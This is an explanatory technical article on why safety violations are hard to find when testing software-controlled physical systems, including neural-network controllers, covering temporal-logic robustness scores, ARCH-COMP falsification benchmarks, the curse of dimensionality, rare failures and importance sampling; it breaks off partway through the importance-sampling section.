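# Why violations are hard to find in AI-controlled physical systems: dimension, rarity and non-linear behaviour

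## Searching a controlled system for a violation

A cyber-physical system is a physical process controlled by software, such as a car with cruise control, a pacemaker, or an aircraft that pulls itself up before it hits the ground. According to the *cyber physical systems* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, the computational and physical parts together define the system's behaviour. Checking the code alone is therefore not enough, because correct code can still produce a bad outcome when the machinery responds in a way the programmer did not foresee.

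Engineers call the physical process the plant and the software that steers it the controller. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the two connect. Sensors measure the state of the plant. The controller combines that measurement with an external input, such as the position of a driver's pedal or a desired pressure, and computes a command. Actuators apply the command, the plant's state changes, and the sensors measure again. Because of this feedback loop, every command depends on the effects of the commands before it.

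A small satellite called InnoCube, launched in January 2025, has run two quite different controllers in the same loop. Both turn the satellite to a given orientation by speeding up or slowing down three internal wheels, and both issue a command once per second. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, give the law of the default controller in full. Leaving aside a sign convention and a small correction factor, it is

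torque = −k_p × (pointing error) − k_d × (rotation rate).

The first term counteracts the error and the second slows the rotation. The two constants, about 0.0040 and 0.0149, were tuned by hand. An engineer can read this law and predict the direction of the command in any situation.

The other controller is a neural network that takes in 39 numbers and produces three torque commands. Most of the inputs are two successive snapshots of the pointing error, the rotation rate, the wheel speeds and the magnetic field. They pass through three layers of 64 units, and a fully connected network of that shape has roughly 11,000 adjustable numbers. Trial-and-error training in a simulator set these numbers over 500 million time steps, with a reward for approaching the target and penalties for drifting away. On its first test in orbit, on 30 October 2025, the network brought the satellite to within one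 degree of the target on every axis in 114 seconds.

The control loop is the same with a network as with a written control law, but the engineer can't read the network's law. Shortly before the first test, the operators tightened the safety limits and capped the rotation rate at 20 degrees per second. The network had been trained without a cap, and Djebko and colleagues expected that it might exceed the limit when turning through a large angle. They trained it further under the new limits, and a separate monitor, the Safety Cage, switches the controller off as soon as it breaks a limit. Even a written law would not have been enough to show whether the satellite could exceed the cap, since the rotation rate also depends on the wheels and the satellite's mass. But with the network, engineers have little to reason from except its behaviour, so the natural approach is to search by experiment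 for a starting orientation and rotation from which the rate passes 20 degrees per second.

### What a test consists of

A tester can vary the initial condition, which is the system's state at the start, and the input signal, which is the external input over time. Some problems involve only one of these. In a standard benchmark based on the F-16 fighter, the tester picks only the initial roll, pitch and yaw angles (roll, for instance, between 36 and 51 degrees), and an automatic recovery system must then keep the aircraft from hitting the ground for 15 seconds. In a problem where a car always starts at rest, the tester chooses only how the pedals are pressed over time. A signal has a value at every instant, so testers usually define it with a short list of numbers, called control points, and a rule for filling in the values between them.

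The outcome of a test has to be simulated, because in general no formula gives the speed 20 seconds later directly from the pedal inputs. The simulator starts from the initial condition and computes the loop forward in small steps until the time is up. Some industrial models take hours for one run, so researchers usually measure effort by the number of simulations rather than by wall-clock time, which also depends on the computer.

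A mathematical proof covering every possible run would make testing unnecessary, but for most systems with continuous or mixed continuous and discrete behaviour the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009, *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*). Practical proof methods exist, but according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), they often fail to scale to large systems because they must account for all possible executions. Simulation is far less demanding because it needs only a model that runs.

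### Requirements with a margin

Before searching for a violation, the tester must state the requirement precisely enough for a computer to check it. Testers usually write it in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. STL statements are built from comparisons, such as "speed is at most 120", which can be combined with words like "and" and "not". The operator "always" means that a statement holds at every moment in a given time window, and "eventually" means that it holds at some moment in the window.

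Corso and colleagues give an example of each operator. An autonomous vehicle must eventually come within 10 feet of its goal, with a limit of 100 seconds. Two aircraft must always avoid being less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. The operators can also be nested. In one benchmark, a neural network holds a magnet in the air at a commanded height. Whenever the magnet strays too far from that height, it must return within two seconds and then stay within tolerance for a full second.

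A run either meets such a requirement or breaks it, and that verdict alone gives a search too little information. Fainekos and Pappas illustrate the problem with two signals and the rule that any dip below −10 must be followed within two time units by a rise above 10. Both signals satisfy the rule, but one does so by such a small margin that a little added noise makes it fail. They therefore proposed measuring how much disturbance a signal can tolerate before the verdict changes. In practice, falsification tools compute a conservative estimate of that tolerance directly from the formula and call it robustness. Robustness is positive when the run meets the requirement and negative when it violates it, and its size gives the margin.

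The calculation works from the inside of the formula outwards. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard rules, which in words are these:

| Part of the requirement | Its robustness |
|---|---|
| a comparison, written as "h is at least 0" | the value of h at that moment |
| not A | the robustness of A with its sign reversed |
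| A and B | the smaller of the two robustness values |
| always A, in a time window | the lowest robustness of A in the window |
| eventually A, in a time window | the highest robustness of A in the window |

For the vehicle that must come within 10 feet of its goal, the requirement is rewritten as "10 minus the distance is at least 0". "Eventually" takes the highest value of 10 minus the distance during the run, so a vehicle whose closest approach is 4 feet scores +6. "And" and "always" take the lowest value. Another benchmark is a steam condenser under neural-network control, whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. The robustness at each moment is the distance to the nearer limit, and the run's score is the lowest of those distances. If the pressure ranges from 87.1 to 87.3 in that window, the score is 0.1.

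With a score in hand, the search for a fault becomes a problem of minimisation. Write M(x₀, u) for the run that the simulator produces from initial condition x₀ and input signal u, and ρ for the robustness of that run with respect to the requirement. Falsification is then the task

minimise ρ(M(x₀, u)) over all allowed x₀ and u,

and any pair with ρ below zero is a counterexample. The search does not have to reach the true minimum. It can stop at the first negative value.

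Song and colleagues describe the basic procedure as a loop. The program simulates some random inputs and computes their robustness scores. It then uses all the scores so far to propose a new input predicted to score lower, simulates that one, and repeats until a score is negative or the simulation budget runs out. The procedure doesn't use the controller's internals, so it applies equally to a control law with two constants and to a neural network. Blind sampling doesn't use scores to choose inputs, and Corso and colleagues describe it as inefficient or even intractable when counterexamples are rare. The scores help only to the extent that lower robustness leads towards a violation, which depends on the system and the requirement.

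### A car that must not pass 120

The most familiar test case in the field is a model of a car with an automatic transmission. Hoxha, Abbas and Fainekos (2015), in *Benchmarks for Temporal Logic Requirements for Automotive Systems*, adapted it from a demonstration by MathWorks, which makes the simulation software Simulink, and proposed it as a standard. The model has two inputs, throttle and brake. The car starts at rest, and the model computes its speed in miles per hour and its engine speed, while switching logic selects one of four gears. The model has no randomness, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs.

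The model is small by industrial standards, with 69 blocks and only two continuous state variables, and it simulates quickly. But it was hard to prove anything about it, which Hoxha and colleagues attributed to the non-linear equations and lookup tables in the engine and vehicle, together with gear changes that depend on the state, the inputs and the time. In 2015 they knew of no algorithm that could verify their requirements for the model. Its controller is ordinary switching logic with no neural network, so the model is a useful reference point for what makes falsification difficult in general.

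The simplest of the current requirements goes by the name AT1: during the first 20 seconds, the speed must always be at most 120. By the rules above, the comparison has robustness 120 minus the speed, and "always" takes the lowest value in the window. The lowest value occurs where the speed is highest, so

robustness of AT1 = 120 − (peak speed in the first 20 seconds).

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues work through two inputs. Each lasts 50 seconds and has seven evenly spaced control points for the throttle, which ranges from 0 to 100, and three for the brake. The brake stays at zero in both.

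In the first run, the throttle is at 100 for the first three control points and at 0 for the other four. The third point falls at about 17 seconds and the fourth at 25, so the throttle is already closing during the last three seconds of the window. The car reaches 119.6 at 20 seconds, a near miss with a robustness of about +0.42. It passes 120 a moment later, but the requirement no longer applies after the window ends.

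In the second input, the throttle stays at 100 and the brake is untouched throughout. The car reaches 120.2 mph at 20 seconds, so the robustness is about −0.21 and the input is a counterexample. A pass-or-fail check would have reported only that the first run passed and the second failed. The robustness scores also give the size of each margin. The first run was less than half a mile per hour from failing, which a search can use to decide where to look next. The second exceeded the limit by only about a fifth of a mile per hour, even at full throttle.

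### A common yardstick

Most published comparisons of search methods follow the rules of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test or verify systems of this kind. It has had a falsification category since 2017. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the current rules and results. The test systems include the transmission, the F-16, five cars driving in a line and a pacemaker. Neural networks control two of the test systems, the levitating magnet and the steam condenser.

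Most search methods involve chance, so each tool is run ten times on each requirement, with a limit of 1,500 simulations per run. The main result is the falsification rate, the number of runs out of ten that found a counterexample. The results also include the mean and median number of simulations those successful runs needed. Unguided random sampling serves as a baseline. Most problems have two versions, and their results are not interchangeable. In one version the participants choose the shape of the input signals, within reason, and in the other the organisers prescribe it.

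The mean number of simulations covers only successful runs, so it can be misleading without the success rate. One requirement for the line of cars is a minimum gap between each car and the next. In 2026, with prescribed input shapes, a tool called ATheNA found a violation in three runs out of ten, and random sampling found one in six out of ten. The successful runs took 46.7 simulations on average with ATheNA and 396.7 with random sampling, which makes ATheNA look more than eight times as fast. But if every failed run used its full 1,500 simulations, ATheNA needed about 3,500 simulations per counterexample and random sampling about 1,400.

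Participants run the experiments on their own machines and submit the inputs they found, and a separate program then checks whether those inputs are legal and violate the requirement. This check has caught discrepancies. For example, FalCAuN looks at signals only at separate points in time, and some of the violations it reported disappeared when the evaluation included what happens between those points. The entries also differ in ways that no checker can correct. ATheNA's team reverse-engineered each model to write extra guidance for the search, while the Ψ-TaLiRo entry shared a single budget of 1,500 simulations among all the requirements of a model. Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner, which seems right, because the figures are good evidence about which requirements are hard but rougher evidence about which tool is best.

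A counterexample proves that the model can violate its requirement, since anyone can rerun it and see the violation, for example by applying full throttle to the transmission model and watching the speed pass 120. The real machine may behave differently if the model is inaccurate. InnoCube's operators had to correct their model after launch, when the satellite turned out to be unexpectedly magnetic. A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists, because an input it did not try might still cause a violation. In 2026 no tool reported a counterexample for the steam condenser, but a year earlier a tool called FReaK, which did not take part in 2026, had found one in all ten of its runs, after 45 simulations on average.

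## How many dimensions the search has and why they cannot be covered

If a tester could simulate every allowed initial condition and input signal, finding no violation would show that none exists. The search space is the set of all these tests, and its dimension is the number of values needed to describe one test. The dimension determines how fast the work of covering the whole space grows, and for most benchmarks it makes full coverage infeasible. It is much less useful for predicting how long it takes to find a single violation.

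### Counting the numbers in a test

The dimensions of the initial conditions are easy to count. The F-16's starting angles, for example, give three. Input signals are harder because no finite list of numbers can describe every possible signal. *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi, 2017) therefore treats the space of inputs as infinite-dimensional.

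Control points make the number of dimensions finite. A rule fills in the values between them, either by holding each value until the next control point, which gives a stepped signal, or by joining the values with straight lines or a smooth curve. With enough control points, straight lines can approximate any continuous signal as closely as the tester likes. Silvetti and colleagues conclude that if a counterexample exists, one also exists for some finite number of control points. Strictly, the violation needs a little margin, so that a close approximation of the signal still breaks the requirement.

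The dimension is then a simple sum:

dimension = number of varied initial conditions + number of control points, added up over all input signals.

If the tester also varies the times of the control points, each point adds two numbers instead of one. The counts for three of the standard benchmarks are as follows.

| Benchmark | What varies from test to test | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission, smooth inputs | 7 throttle values and 3 brake values | 10 |
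| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | initial roll, pitch and yaw | 3 |
| Steam condenser, prescribed inputs | one input, held constant on each of 20 equal segments | 20 |

The number of dimensions depends on what the tester varies, not on the size of the system or its controller. The F-16 model has 16 continuous variables, but only the three starting angles differ between tests. The neural network on the InnoCube satellite has roughly 11,000 adjustable numbers, but training has fixed them all. A search over the satellite's starting orientation and rotation has six dimensions (three angles and three rates), whether the network or the two-constant control law controls it. Replacing a written law with a network therefore does not in itself add dimensions. Varying a controller's raw camera image pixel by pixel does add many, which is one reason to vary a description of the scene instead.

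### The cost of a grid

A simple way to cover a search space is to pick a few values for each number and simulate every combination. If a simulation takes one second, ten values per angle for the F-16 means 1,000 simulations, or about 17 minutes. Ten values for each of the transmission's ten numbers means 10^10 simulations, which would take more than 300 years. For the condenser, even three values per segment means 3^20 simulations, or about 3.5 billion, which would take about 110 years.

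Each additional number multiplies the work by the number of values on its axis, so the total grows exponentially with the dimension. The mathematician Richard Bellman named this problem the "curse of dimensionality" in the 1950s while working on dynamic programming, a method that finds the best sequence of decisions by computing a value for every state the system could be in. Akazaki, Kumazawa and Hasuo apply the phrase to falsification in *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017), because the growth of the input space often makes exhaustive search impossible there too. They see optimisation and machine learning as the remedy.

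The competition's limit of 1,500 simulations is enough for a grid with 11 values per angle on the F-16. On the transmission, it is enough for only two values per control point (2^10 is 1,024), because three would take 59,049 simulations. On the condenser, it is not enough for even two values per segment, because 2^20 is over a million.

Even when an input can take very few values, the number of possible signals is large if the input can change often. Khandait and colleagues report that, for the transmission, the 2026 competition entry FalCAuN allows only three throttle values and two brake values, with control points two seconds apart. A 30-second signal then has 16 control points with six combinations at each, which gives about 2.8 trillion possible signals. FalCAuN learns an approximate model of the car from its simulations and looks for violations in that model instead of trying every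 signal.

### The cost of a proof

Even a complete grid would not prove that the system is safe, because a violation could lie between two grid points. To rule that out, the tester needs to know how much the robustness can change between neighbouring tests.

Rescale each of the n numbers so that it runs from 0 to 1. The search space is now a cube with sides of length 1 (in n dimensions). Define the distance between two tests as the largest difference between them on any single coordinate, and suppose there is a number L such that

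|ρ(a) − ρ(b)| ≤ L × distance(a, b)

for any two tests a and b, where ρ is the robustness. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant. If L is 1, then moving every input from one end of its range to the other changes the robustness by at most 1.

Now simulate test a and suppose its robustness is r, a positive number. A test at distance d from a has a robustness of at least r − L × d, which stays positive as long as d is less than r/L. One simulation therefore rules out violations in a whole cube around a, whose half-side is r/L and whose volume is (2r/L)^n. The search space has volume 1. If no run scores higher than r, the cubes can fill the space only if the number of runs N satisfies

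N ≥ (L/2r)^n.

No method that uses only the same information can get below this count, because a test outside all the cubes could have negative robustness and still be consistent with L and every score measured so far.

The table applies the formula with r = 0.1, again at one second per simulation.

| Dimension | Runs needed if L = 1 | Time | Runs needed if L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 2 minutes | 1,000 |
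| 10 | 9.8 million | 113 days | 10 billion |
| 20 | about 10^14 | 3 million years | 10^20 |

Doubling L or halving the margin r multiplies the count by 8 in three dimensions and by about a million in twenty. A neural-network controller could therefore make a proof require more computation without changing the dimension, since the network may react sharply to a small change in its measurements and so raise L.

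The formula uses the same margin for every run. In practice the margins differ, and most of the runs are needed in the part of the space where the system comes close to its limit. Suppose the peak speed in the transmission model changes by at most 100 mph per unit of distance. A run that peaks at 60 mph has a margin of 60 mph below the limit of 120, so it rules out violations within a distance of 0.6, which may be most of the space. A run that peaks at 119 mph has a margin of 1 mph, so it rules them out only within 0.01.

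Simulations alone can't supply L, because comparing two runs gives only a lower bound on it. A proof requires an upper bound, which has to come from the model's equations. Some systems also have no finite L. In the transmission model, for example, the gear is a whole number, so an arbitrarily small change in the throttle can make the robustness jump for requirements about gear changes.

Engineers use a refined version of this argument. *NeuralExplorer* (Goyal and Duggirala, 2020) describes verification methods that bound a system's sensitivity, meaning how much a run changes when its initial condition changes slightly. The methods use that bound and a set of simulated runs to compute a region certain to contain all the runs in between. C2E2 and DryVR are two well-known tools of this type. A bound that applies only near one run can be much tighter than a single L for the whole space, and C2E2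 has verified the key requirements of a powertrain model with four continuous variables in minutes. But Goyal and Duggirala warn that these methods also suffer from the curse of dimensionality, since the number of runs they need may grow exponentially.

All of this concerns proving that there is no violation. Finding one takes only a single run with negative robustness, however much of the space remains untested. In the ten-dimensional transmission problem, the full-throttle counterexample to AT1, the 120 mph limit, has every number at one end of its range, so it is a corner of the cube. A tester could simulate all 1,024 corners within the competition's limit, and a tester who suspects that full throttle is the dangerous case needs only one simulation.

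The dimension can also overstate how much there is to search. The last two throttle values in that problem apply at about 42 and 50 seconds. They can't affect the speed in the first 20 seconds, so the search for AT1 effectively has at most eight dimensions.

### Choosing the control points

The tester chooses the control points and so partly determines the dimension of the search space. Using fewer control points makes the space smaller, but may also exclude every counterexample.

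Silvetti and colleagues illustrate this with a toy system whose output is simply its input, a step-shaped signal between 0 and 1 that lasts one second. The only signals that violate the requirement stay below 0.2 until 0.51 seconds and above 0.8 from 0.55 seconds onwards, so they have to jump within a 0.04-second window.

With ten equal segments, the nearest possible jumps are at 0.5 and 0.6, so no choice of values can produce a violation. The first equal division that works has eleven segments, because 6/11 is about 0.545. Silvetti and colleagues put the minimum at nine, but 5/9 is about 0.556, which is just too late. Twelve segments fail because the nearest possible jumps are at 0.5 and 0.583. So adding control points is guaranteed to preserve the existing counterexamples only if the new set of times includes all the old ones.

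Eleven segments make a violation possible but very hard to hit by chance. The first six values must fall in the lowest fifth of the range and the other five in the highest fifth, so a random signal succeeds about once in 49 million attempts. If the tester instead describes the signal by two levels and the time of the jump between them, each level has a one-in-five chance of being right and the time has a 4% chance, so a random signal succeeds once in 625 attempts. Both descriptions include counterexamples, but a random signal is almost 80,000 times as likely to be one when it is described by three numbers.

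Silvetti and colleagues propose a method that begins with constant signals and gradually adds control points whose times can vary. They note that each added point makes the signals more expressive but adds two dimensions to the search and requires more simulations. One of their tests on the transmission model used the requirement that if the engine stays at or below 4,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the speed must not exceed 75 in the first ten seconds. Over 50 runs, their method needed 8.5 simulations on average, compared with 43.1 for the best of three standard methods with fixed control points. The gain isn't all due to the control points, since the method also learns a statistical model of the robustness as it runs.

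The steam condenser may be a realistic case in which the description of the signal leaves out the counterexamples. *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) gives results for 50 runs per tool, with up to 300 simulations per run. With the signal divided into the prescribed 20 equal segments, no tool found a violation in any run. When participants could choose the shape of the signal, the tool Breach found a violation in 48 of its 50 runs, using a pulse and varying its period and delay. S-TaLiRo, the MATLAB predecessor of Ψ-TaLiRo, found one in all 50 runs with segments of unequal length, although a gradient-based local search also helped.

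Five years later, the tools were allowed five times as many simulations and still found no violations in the prescribed format. A pulse can be varied with far fewer than 20 numbers, so this result suggests, but does not prove, that the shape of the signals matters more here than how many numbers describe them.

Participants can be tempted to choose control points using what they already know about the solutions. The competition asks them to justify their choice from the problem itself, without such outside knowledge, but the two are hard to separate. The FalStar team, whose tool builds up its inputs step by step in time, used two to four control points. Ernst and colleagues report that this was clearly enough, even beforehand, to falsify all the transmission requirements. The S-TaLiRo team used seven throttle points and three brake points for most of these requirements. For three of them,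 it used only four throttle points and two brake points, explicitly to reduce the dimension.

### Whether more dimensions make a violation harder to find

The 2019 entrants described the same car with different numbers of control points, so their results offer a rough test. *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2019) lists the settings and outcomes, again for 50 runs of up to 300 simulations. The table compares AT1 with AT52, which requires the car to stay in second gear for at least 2.5 seconds each time it shifts into it. The figures in brackets are the mean number of simulations in successful runs.

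| Search | Control points | AT1 | AT52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 3 throttle, 2 brake, at variable times | 50 of 50 (11) | 49 of 50 (72) |
| FalStar, adaptive version | 2 to 4 | 50 of 50 (33) | 26 of 50 (125) |
| S-TaLiRo | 7 throttle, 3 brake | 50 of 50 (119) | 50 of 50 (4) |
| FalStar, tree-search version | one every 5 seconds | none | 50 of 50 (3) |

Searches with more control points did worse on AT1 and better on AT52. Neither pattern can be credited to dimension alone, because the search methods also differ. Breach starts with up to 64 tests in which every control point takes an extreme value, so it finds the full-throttle counterexample to AT1 almost at once. On AT52 these tests seem to have been mostly wasted, since Breach's average of 72 tests is only slightly more than 64. FalStar's adaptive version also tries extreme values first.

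Organisers have sometimes limited the number of changes in a signal because more changes would make falsification too easy. In an engine benchmark from Toyota, the controller must keep the ratio of air to fuel close to its target after a sudden throttle movement. Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2018), in *ARCH-COMP18 Category Report*, ruled out frequent throttle changes for this reason. More changes mean more control points, so in this case the larger space is easier to search.

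Random sampling provides a cleaner comparison because it has no strategy that could suit one format better than the other. Khandait and colleagues ran it in 2026 on both versions of the transmission problem. The version with prescribed inputs uses signals made of steps. In the other, the random baseline probably used the smooth signals of Ψ-TaLiRo, which has random sampling built in.

| Requirement | Smooth inputs | Step-shaped inputs |
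|---|---|---|
| AT51 (stay in first gear after shifting into it) | 1 of 10 (923) | 10 of 10 (20.5) |
| AT54 (the same for fourth gear) | 3 of 10 (932) | 10 of 10 (47.9) |
| AT52 (the same for second gear) | 10 of 10 (4.1) | 10 of 10 (74.1) |
| AT6b (a speed limit while the engine speed stays low) | 10 of 10 (251.3) | 10 of 10 (472.2) |

Dimension doesn't explain the large contrast on AT51 in the expected way, because the step-shaped version, which random sampling solved every time in about 20 simulations, probably has more dimensions than the smooth one. Khandait and colleagues don't give the number of control points for the random baseline, but if it used Ψ-TaLiRo's usual settings, the smooth version has ten dimensions. The step-shaped version allows a change every five seconds, so the shortest permitted run, 33 seconds, has up to seven values per input, or 14 in total. A 50-second run would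 have 20.

The shape of the signals is a more likely explanation. To violate AT51, the car has to drop back into first gear and leave it again within 2.5 seconds. A step can reverse the throttle instantly, while a smooth curve through points more than eight seconds apart changes slowly. ATheNA's extra guidance for this requirement fits that explanation, since it steers the first three throttle values towards 35%, 0% and 50%. But sudden changes don't always help, as random sampling needed more simulations with steps than with smooth signals on AT52 and AT6b.

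An older result makes the AT51 contrast harder to interpret. Ernst and colleagues report that in the 2021 competition S-TaLiRo violated AT51 in all 50 runs with smooth inputs, after 26.7 simulations on average, and in all 50 with steps, after 12.6. The smooth inputs had seven throttle points and three brake points. Smooth signals can therefore violate AT51 quite easily, at least in that set-up. Yet in 2026 two guided methods within Ψ-TaLiRo both failed in all ten runs with smooth inputs and succeeded in all ten with steps. Either S-TaLiRo's search was far better suited to the problem, or the two set-ups differed in some detail that neither competition report gives. Until someone varies the number of control points while keeping the search method and the signal shape the same, we can't use AT51 to determine how much harder an extra dimension makes the search.

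Comparisons across benchmarks are even rougher, but they also count against a simple link between dimension and difficulty. The F-16 problem has only three dimensions, yet in 2019 the most successful randomised tool found a crash in 7 of 50 runs. In the 2025 results that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues reproduce, random sampling failed in all ten runs. By contrast, S-TaLiRo used 126 control points for a wind turbine in 2021 and found violations of all four requirements in every run, after between 3 and 91 simulations on average. The turbine result is weak evidence because the model can also take its wind speed from 13 preset signals, and the organisers hadn't established how that option interacts with the tools' inputs. They therefore left the turbine out of their independent check.

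The five cars driving in a line are a better test, because only the requirement changes while the space and the search method stay the same. With prescribed inputs, the throttle and the brake of the first car each have 20 segments, so the search has 40 dimensions. One requirement is that the distance between the last two cars must reach at least 15 at some point in every 30-second window. In 2026, random sampling found a violation of it in all ten runs, after 12.4 simulations on average. Another requirement is that the same distance must stay at 8 or more for five seconds at some point in every such window. Random sampling never found a violation of that one in ten runs of 1,500 simulations. Both searches sampled the same space, so the difference must lie in how much of that space violates each requirement.

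## How small the violating region is

Let p be the fraction of the search space that violates a requirement. For the first of the two requirements on the line of cars, random sampling needed 12.4 simulations on average to find a violation, so p is about 1/12.4, or 8%. For the second, 15,000 random simulations found no violation, so p must be far smaller.

If a tester draws every test independently and evenly from the whole space, each simulation has the same chance p of violating the requirement. The average number of simulations up to the first violation is then 1/p, and the chance of at least one violation in N simulations is

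1 − (1 − p)^N.

Neither formula contains the dimension, so a requirement with p = 0.01 takes 100 simulations on average, whether a test consists of 3 numbers or 300. Running N = 1/p simulations gives only about a 63% chance of finding a violation, and a 95% chance takes roughly three times as many.

### How extra dimensions can make violations rarer

Dimension still matters indirectly, because it can make p smaller. Suppose a test violates the requirement exactly when k particular coordinates each lie in the top fifth of their range. Then p = 0.2^k.

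| k | p | Average simulations | Chance of success within 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.008 | 125 | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 3,125 | 38% |
| 6 | 0.000064 | 15,625 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 9.8 million | 0.015% |

The number of simulations that random sampling needs depends on how many coordinates a violation restricts and how tightly. With k = 3, it needs 125 simulations whether the space has three dimensions or a thousand.

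The shape of the region matters just as much. Suppose a test has 20 coordinates between 0 and 1, and violates the requirement whenever their average is above 0.6. The violating region is the part of the cube on one side of a flat boundary. It takes up about 6% of the cube, so random sampling needs about 16 simulations on average to find a violation.

The violations might instead form a ball around the centre of the cube. Even the largest ball that fits, which touches every face, takes up only 2.5 × 10^-8 of the volume, so random sampling needs about 41 million simulations. Halving the radius raises that to 43 trillion. In three dimensions, the largest ball would fill 52% of the cube. Unlike the half-space, which restricts only the average of the 20 coordinates, the ball restricts all of them at once.

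### Two requirements on the same car

Two estimates of the violating region's size agree well for AT2, which requires the transmission model's engine speed to stay below 4,750 rpm for the first 10 seconds. With smooth inputs, random sampling in the 2026 competition found a violation in all ten runs, after 7.6 simulations on average. That implies a probability p of about 0.13 that a random simulation violates AT2, although ten runs determine the average only to within about 30%. Khandait and colleagues report estimates of the violating volume from Part-X, a method that divides up the search space and fits a statistical model to each part. For AT2, these range from 0.09 to 0.18.

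Random sampling found no violations of AT1 in ten runs of 1,500 simulations each. Part-X estimates that the violating region fills at most 0.0007 of the search space. The true fraction is probably well below that, since a fraction of 0.0007 should have produced about ten violations in 15,000 simulations.

The full-throttle counterexample exceeds the limit by only about 0.2 mph, so there is little room to ease off the throttle or touch the brake. Suppose, for illustration, that the first three throttle values had to be in the top tenth of their range and the first two brake values in the bottom tenth. Then p would be 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, and the ten runs together would have had a 14% chance of finding at least one violation.

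The average of 1/p simulations applies only to blind sampling. Part-X, which uses the robustness scores to choose its tests, found a violation of AT1 in all ten runs, after 34.9 simulations on average. An engineer might guess a violating input without any search.

The volume estimates may be unreliable, because they often disagree with the random-sampling results. AT6a limits the speed in the first four seconds when the engine speed stays low. With smooth inputs, random sampling needed 74.4 simulations on average, which implies a p of 0.013, but Part-X gives 0.12 to 0.25. For AT2 with step-shaped inputs, random sampling implies 0.053 and Part-X gives 0.12 to 0.28. The estimates can also be too low. For AT52 with steps, Part-X reports a volume of zero, yet random sampling found a violation in every run. So the upper limit of 0.0007 for AT1 would be weak evidence by itself, and the 15,000 misses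 are better evidence that the region is very small.

### Rare under which distribution

These values of p assume that the tester samples uniformly from a box of allowed inputs, and a different way of sampling gives a different p for the same system and requirement. Suppose the tester sets each of the ten control points at random to either its minimum or its maximum. If the first four throttle values are 100 and the first two brake values are 0, the car has full throttle and no brake for 25 seconds and violates AT1. This happens with probability 1/2^6, so sampling this way would need at most 64 simulations on average to find a violation.

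Neither figure measures how often drivers would exceed 120. The benchmark allows both pedals to be pressed at once, and an evenly sampled test has both partly pressed for most of the run. Real drivers rarely press both, but some hold the throttle down.

Corso and colleagues therefore distinguish three tasks. The first, falsification, is finding any violation, however unlikely in practice. The second is finding the most likely violation, and the third is estimating the probability of a violation. The last two require a model of how often each disturbance occurs in the system's environment. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) take on the third task for self-driving cars in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They estimate how likely a safety metric, such as the minimum time to collision, is to fall below a threshold under standard traffic conditions.

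With such a model, rarity and dimension can be compared directly. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) estimated failure probabilities for five problems with plain random (Monte Carlo) sampling. The disturbances are random, with small ones more likely than large ones. In the F-16 problem, for example, the starting position is fixed and noise affects six instrument readings at each of 200 time steps, which gives 1,200 dimensions.

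| Problem | Dimension | Failure probability | Average runs per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 2 | 3.6 × 10^-6 | 275,000 |
| Car at an intersection | 96 | 2.0 × 10^-4 | 5,000 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 100 | 2.1 × 10^-4 | 4,800 |
| Lunar lander | 400 | 5.6 × 10^-7 | 1.8 million |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 1,200 | 1.1 × 10^-4 | 9,100 |

The value for the toy problem follows from its definition, in which two normally distributed numbers must both be extreme. Delecki and colleagues give 3.5 × 10^-5, which is about ten times as large. With either value, failures are rarer in the two-dimensional problem than in the 1,200-dimensional one. The lander required the most computation, because collecting 1,000 failures took two billion simulations, equivalent to 520 days on a single processor core.

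### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, named this difficulty the curse of rarity. The events of interest are so improbable that most of the data contain hardly any information about them. They describe this as completely different from the curse of dimensionality. A self-driving car as safe as a human driver would have a fatal accident about once every 100 million miles on average. Every improvement in safety makes the remaining failures rarer and so harder to study.

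The published version, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), defines the rarity of an event as r = −log₁₀(its probability), so a one-in-a-million event has a rarity of 6. Training adjusts a neural network in a direction estimated by averaging over many samples. Suppose that ordinary driving adds only noise to this average, and that the noise is about as strong in ordinary situations as in critical ones. The paper shows that discarding the contributions from ordinary driving then leaves the average unchanged but reduces its variance by a factor of at least 10^r, which is a million for a one-in-a-million event. Liu and Feng expect the assumption about the noise to hold mainly at the start of training.

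The 2024 version describes the curse as a combination of rare events and many variables, which blurs the earlier distinction. But the factor of 10^r depends only on the probability, so the mathematics fits the 2022 description better.

Liu and Feng explain that the two curses make each other worse in practice. Deep learning copes well with many variables but struggles when almost none of its examples are critical. Methods designed for rare events can handle that imbalance, but the main one, importance sampling, tends to break down when there are many variables.

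### Importance sampling

Estimating p takes far more simulations than finding one violation. With N random simulations, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(Np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 observed violations. For p = 10^-r, that means 10^(r+2) simulations. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule.

Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing tests from a distribution in which failures are more common, and then correcting for the change. Let f be the original probability density and g the new one. Each test x gets the weight f(x)/g(x), and the estimate is

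p ≈ (sum of the weights of the failed tests) / N.

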